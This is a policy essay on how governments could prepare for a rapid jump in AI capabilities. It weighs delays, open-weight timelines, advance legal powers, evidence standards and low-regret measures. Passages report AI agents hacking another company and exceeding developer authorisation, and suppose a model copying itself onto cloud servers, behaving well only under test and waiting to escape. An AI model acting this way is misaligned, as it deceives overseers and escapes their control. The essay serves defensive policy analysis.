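Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, thinks policy on superintelligence will become workable only once human-level systems are in wide use, because voters and politicians will then care enough to consider measures on the right scale and researchers will have a better idea of what comes next. Until then, he would improve the conditions for good decisions, for example by softening the shock to jobs, widening access to AI across countries and helping officials understand the technology.

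Whether a response that waits for the threat can arrive in time depends on there being some years between human-level systems and superintelligence. Leicht expects such a gap, and he acknowledges that his argument doesn't apply for people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion. If the gap were only a few months, it might be too late to build anything by the time the public was alarmed and the technology was clear. Leicht also warns that a shock could come too late to give states the capacity to act.

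By 2026 Leicht wanted Congress to pass something soon. In *Locked Down*, he argues that the administration was taking control of model releases one improvised step at a time. Each intervention tends to start as an overreach and is then partly withdrawn, but some of it usually remains. This is a serious problem for the argument from path dependency, because a government without a law doesn't necessarily keep its options open. Officials can also entrench mistakes through habit and secret guidance, which are harder to challenge than a statute.

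### Adding up the delays

A response arrives in time only if the total time needed to detect a dangerous capability, decide what to do and carry out the decision is shorter than the time until the capability is widely available. The times in this table are invented, but they show which delays matter most.

| | Detect | Decide | Carry out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 2 months | 6 months | 4 months | 12 months |
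| Evaluators, staff and plans in place | 2 weeks | 6 months | 2 months | 8½ months |
| The same, plus a legal power and a trigger fixed in advance | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 months | 3 months |

If the capability spreads after six and a half months, only the government in the bottom row responds in time. Good evaluators and plans save three and a half months, but a slow decision takes longer than the time left. If faster AI research cut the available time to two months, all three governments would be late.

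Assuming that a decision takes six months is not pessimistic. The White House took about four months to get from Amodei's warning to its review framework, and that was without new legislation. Most of the SAFE AI Act would apply only 18 months after enactment. In that time, the length of task that models can complete will grow about 23-fold if it keeps doubling every four months, or about sixfold if it doubles every seven months.

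These figures measure task length, and a model that can handle tasks 23 times as long isn't 23 times as dangerous. Many long tasks are harmless. Danger is more likely to rise in steps, each time models become able to complete a new kind of attack. Suppose an attack would take an expert 200 hours, and the best model can do 16-hour tasks half the time. On the faster trend, models would reach 200 hours after about 15 months, three months before the Act's standards applied. On the slower trend, they would take about 25 months, seven months after the standards applied. The same delay can be acceptable or too long, depending on a growth rate that researchers still dispute and a threshold nobody knows.

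Some harms happen before anyone detects the threat. OpenAI took a week to work out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so no government could have responded in time to prevent the attack. Only precautions already in place, such as better isolation of the test environment, could have helped.

### The open-weight deadline

The deadline for restricting a closed model comes when somebody publishes an open-weight model that can do the same thing. On cybersecurity, open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in October, but the lag varies between models and between kinds of task, so a cautious government might plan for four months. Suppose a dangerous capability first appeared in a closed model on the day SAFE became law. People could have downloaded an open-weight equivalent for almost a year before most of the Act applied if the lag were six to seven months,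 or for 14 months if it were four.

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it runs the model on computers it controls, so it can still add safeguards, close a user's account or shut the model down, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 after the June order. Once the weights are published, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own machine, and an order to the developer doesn't affect those copies. Users can also train away the model's refusals, and a separate filter that screens requests works only if the user installs it. A government could still press cloud companies not to host the model. That would inconvenience people without their own hardware, but a state or a well-funded criminal group would have its own.

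A government that expects to miss this deadline should put more of its effort into defences outside the models, such as software patches and DNA screening, which work just as well after the deadline has passed.

### Why defenders get an interval

Dangerous capabilities usually reach a few rich developers before they reach everyone else. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) explain why with a simple model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, each dollar of training buys more performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. More people can then afford to train a model of a given quality (the access effect), and everyone, including the leaders, gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

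Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability costs $1 billion today, and training efficiency triples every year. A group with $100 million to spend can train a model with that capability after about two years and one month. By then, a leader that still spends $1 billion can train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. During those two years, defenders can use the leader's model to find and fix weaknesses. When the capability spreads, they still have a better model.

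A rapid jump would shorten this interval. If efficiency rose tenfold every year, the smaller group would catch up after one year. The leader's model would be as far ahead as in the slower case, but defenders would have less than half the time to use it. Faster AI research would only partly speed up their work, because people still have to install patches and replace old equipment.

Other things can shorten the interval too:

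- A leader publishes its parameters or a thief steals them, and the interval ends at once.
- Rivals train their own models on the leader's answers, a method called distillation, and catch up without paying for all the research.
- Nobody notices the capability until after release, so attackers may find it as soon as defenders do.
- The leader's models stop getting better at the relevant task, which lets the followers draw level.

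Leaders can also lengthen the interval by keeping their best methods secret or raising their spending faster than everyone else. Pilz and colleagues assume in their basic model that all developers share efficiency gains and spend a constant amount, so my figures probably overstate how quickly small groups catch up.

Even a long interval helps only if defenders can use it. Cyber defenders can patch the flaws that a model finds, but a better model may not be able to design a cure for a biological agent that a weaker model helped create. Defenders may also need permission to let AI systems into sensitive networks, and companies may not build defensive tools unless a government pays for them. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments learn about new capabilities from the leading developers before the access effect makes those capabilities available to more actors.

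### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock propose a strategy they call radical optionality, in which a government avoids heavy regulation for now but builds the ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how, that some government oversight will eventually be unavoidable, and that building the institutions for it will take years. They argue that if a government starts building them only once the danger is unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response.

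The strategy requires several measures now. Developers would report test results and security measures to a federal office. Employees who warned the government about serious dangers would have legal protection even if no company had broken the law. CAISI would get a basis in statute and more money, and the government could sign up a "reserve corps" of private experts to call on in an emergency. A House draft from June, described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, would have covered part of this by authorising $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. The executive branch had created the centre, and Congress had never formally authorised it.

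In the table, these measures move a government from the top row to the middle one. They shorten detection and execution, but a well-informed government can still argue for six months about what to do. Winter and Bullock's claim that almost any amount of spending would be worthwhile also seems too strong. They reason that even a 5% chance of helping with such a large change would justify the money, but the same reasoning could justify many bad programmes. Money isn't the only limit either, since they themselves describe how hard it is for governments to hire AI experts.

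The clearest risk is that the government loses its capacity to respond before it needs it. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule for the most advanced systems, but the government dropped it after Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Winter and Bullock estimated that the rule would require about five companies to each send an email every few months, and the companies hadn't objected to the basic idea. Evaluators also lose their skills or leave if nobody gives them current models to test.

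Winter and Bullock concede that regulators with new powers may start to use them where they aren't needed. Reporting duties could become onerous, and broad whistleblower rules could help people steal trade secrets. These harms are real, but much smaller than those of a mistaken ban, and elected officials could correct them as they appeared.

Ball is closer to this position than the word "waiting" suggests, since he accepts small steps now and favours private supervisors that the government would charter and audit. Winter and Bullock reply that the government would need people competent enough to oversee those supervisors, so his plan also requires public capacity.

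### RAND's Freedom of Action strategy

RAND published a broader plan in September. As Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises it, the United States doesn't know enough to commit itself to one strategy for superintelligence and should pay to keep several available. RAND describes seven of them:

- dominance over other countries' AI development
- joint development with China
- informal coordination, with preparation for incidents
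- a verified global moratorium
- deterrence, in which the country halts its own most advanced work and stops foreign programmes by force if necessary
- protected settlements, as a last resort
- acceleration, which relies on markets and competition to make AI safe

The choice depends on how close the danger is, whether people can coexist with very advanced AI, whether countries can restrain themselves, whether one of them could gain a decisive lead, and whether anyone can suppress a rival's programme. In RAND's video presentation *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026), Matt Chessen argues that committing too early or too late closes off options. RAND had already complained in a March paper on resilience (2026) that the wait-and-see approach had failed to strengthen institutions.

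Freedom of Action calls for more preparation than radical optionality does. The government would have to track advanced AI and computing power at home and abroad, develop ways to verify an international agreement, reform its security agencies, and write "break-glass" plans for crises. Clark, who works at Anthropic, thinks the country has so far chosen to accelerate and has spent almost nothing on ways to slow down.

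The options can interfere with each other. If the United States prepares to destroy foreign AI programmes, China has less reason to trust it with joint development. A system for tracking chips could verify a treaty, but an administration could also use it to watch domestic companies or help a favoured one. Keeping every option open can also become an excuse for never choosing one. Some options expire, because tracking chips from the factory is much easier than finding them after years of unrecorded sales.

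A break-glass plan can go out of date without anyone noticing. A plan written in 2026 might name officials who have since left and assume a model runs in one data centre when it now runs in twenty. Regular exercises would expose such errors, but they take up the time of the few experts who are also supposed to test new models.

### Powers granted in advance

Congress could shorten the decision itself by passing a law authorizing an agency now to act only after a defined trigger is met. Such a law is the difference between the middle and bottom rows of the table. Trump could veto it, and it would also need a trigger that evaluators can measure and a court that can review an order within days.

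Winter and Bullock deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries against an American company because of its position in a contract negotiation. Yet in a real emergency, a president might need to cut off a supplier or force a change to a model very quickly, and the powers to do that would also let a president act quickly against a political enemy.

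Leicht describes a quieter abuse in which officials delay a release by dragging out the tests, without formally blocking it, once the NSA sees each new model first and has four weeks to consider it. A testing deadline like the one in Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would limit such delays, and an emergency order could likewise lapse after 30 days unless a judge extended it.

Refusing to grant any power in advance is also risky, because Congress may grant far more in a panic. Leicht's example is the PATRIOT Act, which Congress rushed through after the attacks of September 2001 and which expanded executive power. Lawmakers who write the limits beforehand have at least some chance of keeping the powers narrow. This is a good argument for acting before a disaster, although how calm Congress would be after the summer of 2026 is debatable.

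An unused power becomes outdated when the definition of its trigger does, as SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have. Congress could let an agency update the definition, but the agency could then expand its own authority. If the power expired every three years unless Congress renewed it, lawmakers would have to review it, but a distracted Congress might let it lapse just before it was needed.

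### A joint congressional committee

Lawmakers could also try to speed up Congress. The Center for American Progress, a centre-left think tank, proposes a committee of both chambers in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* because it considers the danger from automated AI research serious and urgent. The committee could bring together work now divided among several committees. The chambers could create it by a resolution that doesn't go to the president, so Democrats could start in January without Trump's agreement, though they would need to overcome objections from their own committee leaders.

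The committee would save time only if it had subpoena power, staff who can handle classified and commercial secrets, and above all a way to bring its bills to a vote. Many select committees can only investigate and recommend. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that earlier working groups and new committees on AI produced only basic proposals and road maps. A new committee could easily be used for hostile hearings, or give every other committee a reason to put off its own bill.

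Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, prefers a bipartisan commission with members from outside government, and would require embedded reviewers immediately rather than wait for its report. She cites the commissions that followed the Cold War and the attacks of September 2001 as examples of rapid consensus. But Congress created the second commission more than a year after the attacks, and it took another 20 months to publish its report. With a four-month doubling time, the tasks that AI can complete would grow 32-fold in those 20 months.

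Expert staff may be worth more than a new committee, because they can keep working between crises. Congress once had such a staff in its Office of Technology Assessment. Moran (2026) recounts in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that Republicans under Newt Gingrich dismantled the office in 1995, and he wants Congress to rebuild it. Such an office is easy to cut in a quiet year, and rebuilding it takes much longer than closing it.

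## Is policy for a rapid jump too theoretical to act on?

Expert staff, crisis plans and emergency powers all cost something now, and they prepare for a jump that may never come. Plenty of people therefore think governments should leave the subject to theorists. Their reasons differ, and an answer to one often leaves the others untouched:

- There is no evidence. A government should restrict a technology only on evidence of harm, and nobody has observed a rapid jump or a disaster resulting from one. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who used much the same argument about catastrophic risks when he vetoed SB 1047. They also quote the investor Martin Casado, who applies it to new AI rules in general.
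- The right policy depends on which future arrives. Nobody can tell which one will, so a measure that a government picks now will probably be the wrong one. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, takes a jump very seriously but finds it hard to tell whether some attractive proposals would help or hurt.
- The subject diverts attention from present harms. Lawmakers have little time, and they should spend it on people whom AI is already hurting. In a 2024 letter that Casper and colleagues also quote, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress complained of SB 1047's "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks".
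- Nothing a government does would change the outcome. If an intelligence explosion is possible, somebody will start one, and slowing AI down only postpones it. Noah Smith argued this in Noahpinion in November 2026.
- The targeted approach is itself too vague. "Keep competition and answer credible threats" doesn't say who decides that a threat is credible, what triggers a response, or what power the government would use. Casper and colleagues make a similar complaint about a proposal from other researchers.

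### The dispute over evidence

While Newsom was deciding on SB 1047, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that "highly committal" policy should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because a law written without understanding the risks may do more harm than good. Until the evidence meets that standard, they wanted governments to pay for research on marginal risk, get more information from developers and build an early-warning system. They also wanted a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a specific model capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. Transformer noted that this blueprint looks a lot like if-then commitments.

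Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies control much of it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Harms that are hard to measure also get less study, and a rare disaster does not show up in the evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies also used calls for more research to delay rules for decades.

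The tobacco comparison gives good reason to check who is asking for more research, since an industry can exploit uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the uncertainty about AI is fake. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 2024 proposal's 17 authors had company ties that the article didn't disclose. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't refute the proposal.

Their distinction between substantive and process rules is more useful. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, while process rules govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule. But it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

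A government can have good reason to demand reports about a danger that doesn't yet justify a ban. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a certain kind of AI research is dangerous enough to cause $100 billion in damage, and that a ban would prevent the damage but cost $20 billion. The ban isn't worthwhile, because the expected damage is only $10 billion. Now suppose that a reporting rule would reveal in time whether the danger was real. The government could then ban the research only if it was dangerous, and would gain $80 billion in one case out of ten, or $8 billion on average. If the reports caught the danger only half the time and never raised a false alarm, they would still be worth $4 billion.

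Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including frontier model registration, outside risk assessments, reports on compute use, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government AI institute. American states have since required some of the other measures, but their laws have gaps. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, notes that neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had hacked other companies.

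Casper and colleagues go too far when they call the downside of some process rules practically negligible. A detailed report on a company's security can help a thief, and fixed paperwork costs hurt small companies most. Process rules can also grow into substantive ones. *Pitfalls* replies that this would happen only if the new evidence persuaded lawmakers. That is a decent answer, but it leaves out lobbying and habit. Evidence also helps only if someone is allowed to act on it, and a reporting law alone would not make officials act on what they learn.

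The two groups disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Bommasani and colleagues asked for strong evidence only before highly committal policy. By 2025, a larger group that included most of them wanted policy to help produce evidence faster, and proposed, for example, legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that governments should help experts form a scientific consensus. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts prediction and simulation as evidence alongside observed harm, which is a looser standard than Newsom's veto seemed to set.

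It is still unsettled how much evidence a substantive rule needs. A ban on frontier training is clearly "highly committal" and a registration form clearly isn't, but a 60-day limit on who can use a new model's hacking abilities is somewhere in between. The standard should depend on how burdensome the measure is and how large the possible harm is, so it would be a mistake to apply the same one to all AI policy.

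After the events of 2026, the claim that there is no evidence is plainly wrong about cyberattacks and about AI agents that go beyond what their developers authorised, but it is still mostly right about the jump itself. METR found that progress had roughly doubled at one company, but nobody has seen years of progress happen in months, and the Institute for Progress notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August.

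Governments routinely prepare for events that haven't happened, so waiting for proof of the jump would be odd. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, gives the example of a crisis over Taiwan. Defence planners may disagree about how likely one is, but they plan for it because it is plausible and would matter a great deal.

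### AI as a normal technology

The most developed sceptical position comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, they argued that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predicted that AI would spread through society much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They argued that new capabilities affect the economy slowly because companies must first build products, change how people work and deal with regulation, and that drastic measures against a superintelligence that may never come could therefore make things worse.

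Narayanan and Kapoor have since kept to this view. Two of their later essays are listed in *At a glance*. One, from May 2025, argues that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", from August 2026, covers two case studies, apparently the same two that Kirgis and colleagues had described in July. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they tried to clear up confusion about the thesis and announced that they were expanding it into a book.

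However, Kapoor and Narayanan still think governments should act. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked what would follow if the original essay was wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that misuse of AI is a serious risk and accept that their argument about slow adoption doesn't cover it, because an attacker can use a new model without reorganising a company first.

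They object to "extraordinary" intervention, which they describe as a matter of degree. An intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts something before there is evidence of harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. The June order against Claude Fable 5 was extraordinary in all three ways. The executive issued it without public evidence or a new law, and it cut off ordinary customers. Voluntary testing before release is much less extraordinary by these measures, and they think it could give defenders useful time.

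Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. Countries could slow the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and open-weight models match the best closed ones within months. A government that tried to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, then perhaps ordinary access to closed ones, then even the movement of researchers. They reasonably ask supporters of such restrictions to say how far they would go.

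One of their comparisons is less reassuring. They point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and that defenders ended up benefiting because they had better access to their own systems. But these traditional tools mostly just find flaws, whereas Mythos Preview took over a whole simulated network. Because it automates far more of the attack, the past is only a rough guide to whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

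The argument from slow adoption is also weakest for automated AI research, because a company that has trained a better model can use it for research the same day, without having to persuade customers. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that a jump in capabilities would transform hospitals or law firms within months. But whether the jump happens depends on other things, such as how well AI agents do open-ended research, and Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on that question so far consists largely of two case studies.

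Resilience also requires governments to spend money and coordinate many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this and has an underwhelming record on resilience. They still lean towards fixing normal policymaking. That seems right over ten years, but it is less helpful if governments have only one year.

### Smith's argument that it makes no difference

Smith thinks people argue too much about whether an intelligence explosion is coming. If some level of AI capability would set one off, he argues, developers will reach that level. Halving the pace of progress would only delay the explosion, say from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. Preventing it would take a complete halt, which Smith doesn't believe is achievable. He draws on the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that automation brings such large competitive advantages that a law against it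 would only ensure that someone else achieved it first. Smith is a little more optimistic than Vinge because he thinks frightened governments could slow AI down. But he expects that once an explosion began, safety research would immediately fall behind.

The weak point is the assumption that an explosion goes the same way whenever it starts and whatever people have done beforehand. In two extra years, a government could get post-quantum encryption into most of its important systems, help utilities fix old software and make it much harder to steal from the leading developers. It could also find ways to see what is happening inside those companies. Smith treats a few years as unimportant, but most of the defences in a targeted response take about that long to build.

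Smith's argument also depends on how fast AI capabilities grow. In Chan and colleagues' projection, progress speeds up tenfold, which would be extremely disruptive but would leave people weeks or months to react to each new capability. If AI became godlike within days, Smith would probably be right that a government's earlier actions would matter little. He reasons mostly about this second case, but the available models give little reason to plan only for it.

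Smith's other argument supports targeted measures. He doubts that an explosion would be more dangerous than the fast progress already under way, or even that we could tell the two apart. He notes that within about three years AI went from failing at addition to solving problems that human mathematicians had been unable to solve. If ordinary progress is this fast, a government can respond to the threat of cyberattacks or biological weapons without first deciding whether an explosion is coming.

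Smith adds that technologies often do little until they become worth adopting, and then raise productivity very quickly wherever people use them, citing studies of electrification and computerised machines. On this view, steady progress can still have sudden effects. That conflicts with the claim by Narayanan and Kapoor, who like Smith are well-known sceptics of planning for a jump, that no capability threshold will have such effects.

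In 2026 the American government delayed access to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Those delays are evidence against the broad claim that governments can't affect anything. But they provide very little evidence about whether any government could stop an explosion, so they don't refute the narrower premise that Smith relies on.

### Present harms

People already use AI to run scams and make fake sexual images of real people, and AI systems already make biased decisions and leak private information. Time that committees spend on a possible intelligence explosion can't go to these problems.

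The objection has become less persuasive since Lofgren's letter because some of the hypothetical risks, such as a hospital losing its records to an AI-assisted attack, are now present ones. Some measures also address both present and hypothetical risks. Incident reporting and whistleblower protections can reveal biased products as well as dangerous ones, if the law defines incidents broadly enough.

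But the overlap is only partial. Screening DNA orders does nothing for a teenager whose classmates have made fake nude pictures of her, and an evaluator who tests models for hacking skills isn't checking software that sorts job applications. A government that takes on new work to prepare for a jump needs new staff for it. Otherwise the work will take people away from present harms, as the objection holds.

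Demanding strong evidence of harm before regulating doesn't reliably protect present victims either. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a technology policy adviser, who dismissed rules against AI discrimination because there hadn't been "massive evidence" of it. People can make the same demand to oppose rules on present harms as well as future ones.

### Four attempts to find measures that suit many futures

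If the right policy depends on how AI develops, a government can look for measures that work in several scenarios. A measure is "low-regret" if it is worth taking whether or not a rapid jump occurs. Several groups have tried to find such measures, using rather different methods.

The Institute for Progress published the 23 recommendations by Fist and colleagues partly in response to a July 2026 open letter. In it, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the American government to help build the tools to "pace" automated AI research. They claimed that companies were close to fully automating this research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that the option to slow down was a good remedy. The institute found decent empirical support for the claim about automation, but thought the other two relied more on qualitative argument. It also called "pacing" a vague term that could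 cover many policies.

It therefore set five tests for any measure adopted now. The measure should:

- target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous
- avoid putting careful companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse

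The recommendations are much more concrete than the letter. CAISI would get at least $84 million a year, which the institute earlier estimated would pay for 184 staff, and could send some of them to work at AI developers. CAISI would also write guidelines for a sudden acceleration, but no one would have to commit to following them. The institute thinks the guidelines would help mainly by making officials and companies plan for the day after a jump begins.

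Some recommendations pass the tests better than others. The institute wants developers to publish technical measurements of how far they have automated their research, but it doesn't want the law to require this. That keeps the burden low, but a company can refuse if it considers the figures commercially sensitive, as Anthropic did with much of METR's assessment. The institute also recommends stricter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and whether those are low-regret is much more debatable.

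The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* tested policies for Europe against five futures: a plateau, domination by a few companies, an arms race between America and China, international cooperation after an incident, and a takeoff in which AI fully automates its own development. Its evaluators judged more than 40 options on urgency, political prospects, difficulty and performance in each future, and also picked their ten favourites. Twenty options remained, including AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure, hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, and research on making models harder to misuse.

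This method finds useful policies, but it tends to favour ones that would be good ideas anyway. The top option is a unified European capital market, which the centre considers critical if a few companies dominate and still valuable if AI progress plateaus. It would help Europe even if AI disappeared, but it is a very indirect response to a jump, and the centre rates its political prospects as low and its difficulty as high. The centre also warns governments not to pick single items from the list, since several depend on each other. The scores therefore understate the risk of policies that work only if a government adopts several others.

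*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) starts from what a government must be able to do in a crisis instead of ranking risks by likelihood. It cites Britain as a warning. Pandemic influenza topped the national risk register there from 2008 to 2020, but the plans worked badly against COVID-19 because they didn't account for spread by people without symptoms.

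Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Planners can ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and whether that agency could legally make the cloud company shut the model down, even if they don't know how likely the scenario is. If nobody can answer, the government has found a gap in its preparations.

The method uses eight scenarios for each of four threats: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and concentration of power. The scenarios differ as much as possible so that planners prepare for a range of crises. Raters judge whether each government capability applies in a scenario, then rate its effectiveness and its harm to others from 1 to 3. A capability counts as "no-regret" in a scenario if it applies and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and at most 2 for harm. If the power to cut off a cloud customer met these conditions in 12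 of the 32 scenarios, its score would be 12/32, or about 38%.

In a pilot, the abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked highest under most decision rules. If this ranking holds, officials could start on both before agreeing on how much risk to accept. But coordination seems to help in many crises while ending very few. When the researchers counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions scored just 4%, while containing the deployment of a model rose to 32%.

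The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and no more than two people rated each, so Mengesha and colleagues rightly put little weight on the ranking. Responding to some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If that pattern held up, a government that had built ten of the 12 might be hardly better off than one that had built none. Low-regret measures are attractive partly because a government can add them one at a time, but that advantage would mostly disappear in such a crisis.

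Marsh, a visiting fellow at the research centre Constellation who has worked with the forecasting group AI Futures, considers how proposals would play out in four scenarios. In Plan A, America and China agree to slow down. In Plan B, the American government builds a lead of at least a year and uses it for safety research. Plan C leaves that work to companies that worry about safety, and in Plan D companies simply race. He is comfortable with only a few specific policies: a joint committee of Congress on AGI, a registry of AI chips, and a ready-made way to convert data centres so that they can run approved models but not train new ones.

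Two careful attempts to find robust measures disagree about some of the most prominent ones. The Institute for Progress recommends tighter chip controls and better protection of model parameters. Marsh is unsure about export controls because a larger American lead might leave more time for safety work but could also make America less willing to sign an agreement that China wanted. He is also unsure about highly secure data centres, although they would greatly reduce the risk of theft.

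His verdict is an informed judgement, since he doesn't publish scores for the proposals he rejects. All four of his plans assume that someone builds AGI, and all of Mengesha and colleagues' scenarios assume a crisis. A policy can therefore do well in both exercises and still waste money if AI stalls. Of these four efforts, only the Centre for Future Generations' explicitly tests its options against a plateau.

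### Five measures in three futures

The table applies the low-regret test to five measures, and its entries are judgements. In a plateau, AI improves little from its level in late 2026. Under steady progress, the recent trend continues. In a rapid jump, several years of progress happen in one year.

| Measure | Plateau | Steady progress | Rapid jump | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix neglected software and help small utilities | Worth it, because criminals already use existing models | Worth it, and more each year | Very valuable if most of the work is done beforehand | Low-regret |
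| Screen all DNA orders | Worth it, because people could misuse DNA without AI | Worth it, with regular updates | Very valuable, but new designs may evade old software | Low-regret |
| Expand CAISI to 184 staff | Somewhat useful, probably too large | Worth it | Essential, and too slow to build once the jump starts | Low-regret at a modest size |
| Develop a way to convert data centres to running models only | Mostly wasted | Useful if countries want an agreement | Could slow training without switching AI off | Cheap insurance |
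| Make developers wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next | Small benefit, some lost progress | Costly delay to useful products | Time to test each generation before it builds another | Pays off mainly in a jump |

The first three measures in the table would be sensible even without an intelligence explosion, which is a strong reply to the claim that policy has to wait until someone can predict the future. But they cover only part of what a jump might require, and the measures that deal most directly with automated research are at the bottom of the table.

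A measure can fail the low-regret test and still be worth adopting. Suppose the data centre technology costs $200 million to develop, brings no benefit in the first two futures and prevents $10 billion of damage in a jump. It is worth developing if the chance of a jump is above 2%. Now suppose the 90-day wait costs the economy $30 billion in lost progress and prevents $100 billion of damage in a jump. The wait is worth imposing only if the chance is above 30%. A government could reasonably develop the technology now and prepare a waiting rule that comes into force only when a trigger is met.

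### Who decides, on what trigger and with what power?

The complaint that targeted response is vague is a serious one. Casper and colleagues called Bommasani's proposed milestones "unworkably vague" because nobody could tell when researchers had met them. For example, one milestone was a taxonomy of risks, but other researchers had already published one. "Answer credible threats" is vague in the same way, since a government could claim to be following it whether it did almost nothing or banned a new model every month.

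The objection that such policy is too theoretical to act on grew stronger in 2026. American officials did respond to threats, but different offices made the decisions, the thresholds were secret, and the main legal power was an export control poorly suited to the problem. The slogan also gives no guidance when its two halves conflict, for example when only one developer has a dangerous capability and restricting it would let a rival take the lead.

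However, vagueness is easier to fix than the other problems. The slogan is vague, but a law can name the evaluators, the threshold and the official who may act. If the law restricted every developer whose model crossed that threshold, it would also resolve the easier conflicts with competition.

Evaluators already have tests on which to base a threshold for cyberattack, but a trigger for automated research is much harder to write. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments rethink their plans when AI can complete several-week software projects by itself, or when AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Anthropic's own figure for work that AI does with only high-level supervision had risen to 26% by August. A 50% trigger could be close, but only if "substantially automate" means roughly what Anthropic measured, and no law or standard yet defines how to count it.

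## When would targeted measures not be enough?

Even a well-written trigger for automated research works only if somebody notices the danger, there is time to respond, and people can repair any damage done in the meantime. If one of these conditions isn't met, a government may need something broader than a series of targeted measures.

### Four ways the approach can fail

Answering threats one by one relies on learning from mistakes, so it fails if the first mistake is permanent. The MIT professor Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, made this point in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Liron Shapira. Ball said that a company whose system did harm would have to pay for the damage, and Tegmark asked whom it would pay if everyone were dead. Ball conceded that liability would not help in that case, and that extreme risks can justify other policies. But he hadn't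 seen a persuasive account of how extinction would happen, and he doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government.

Estimates of the chance of such a disaster vary widely. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, think human extinction is the likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. Amodei's one-in-four estimate includes futures that go very badly without everyone dying, and Forethought puts the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%. Ball thinks the danger is less likely than Tegmark does, while Narayanan and Kapoor think such estimates are meaningless. Much of the disagreement is about whether people could keep testing and correcting systems smarter than themselves, since MIRI thinks people would get only one real attempt.

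Small risks also add up. If each new generation of models had a 2% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the total chance after 20 generations would be about 33%. Doubling the time between generations would delay the risk without reducing it, unless developers used the time to make each generation safer.

A threat might also give no warning. A model could behave well in tests because it recognises them as tests, and a system capable of planning an escape would have good reason to wait until it could succeed. It is somewhat reassuring that AI agents misbehaved clumsily and repeatedly in 2026, long before they could do permanent damage, but stronger systems may not fail as visibly.

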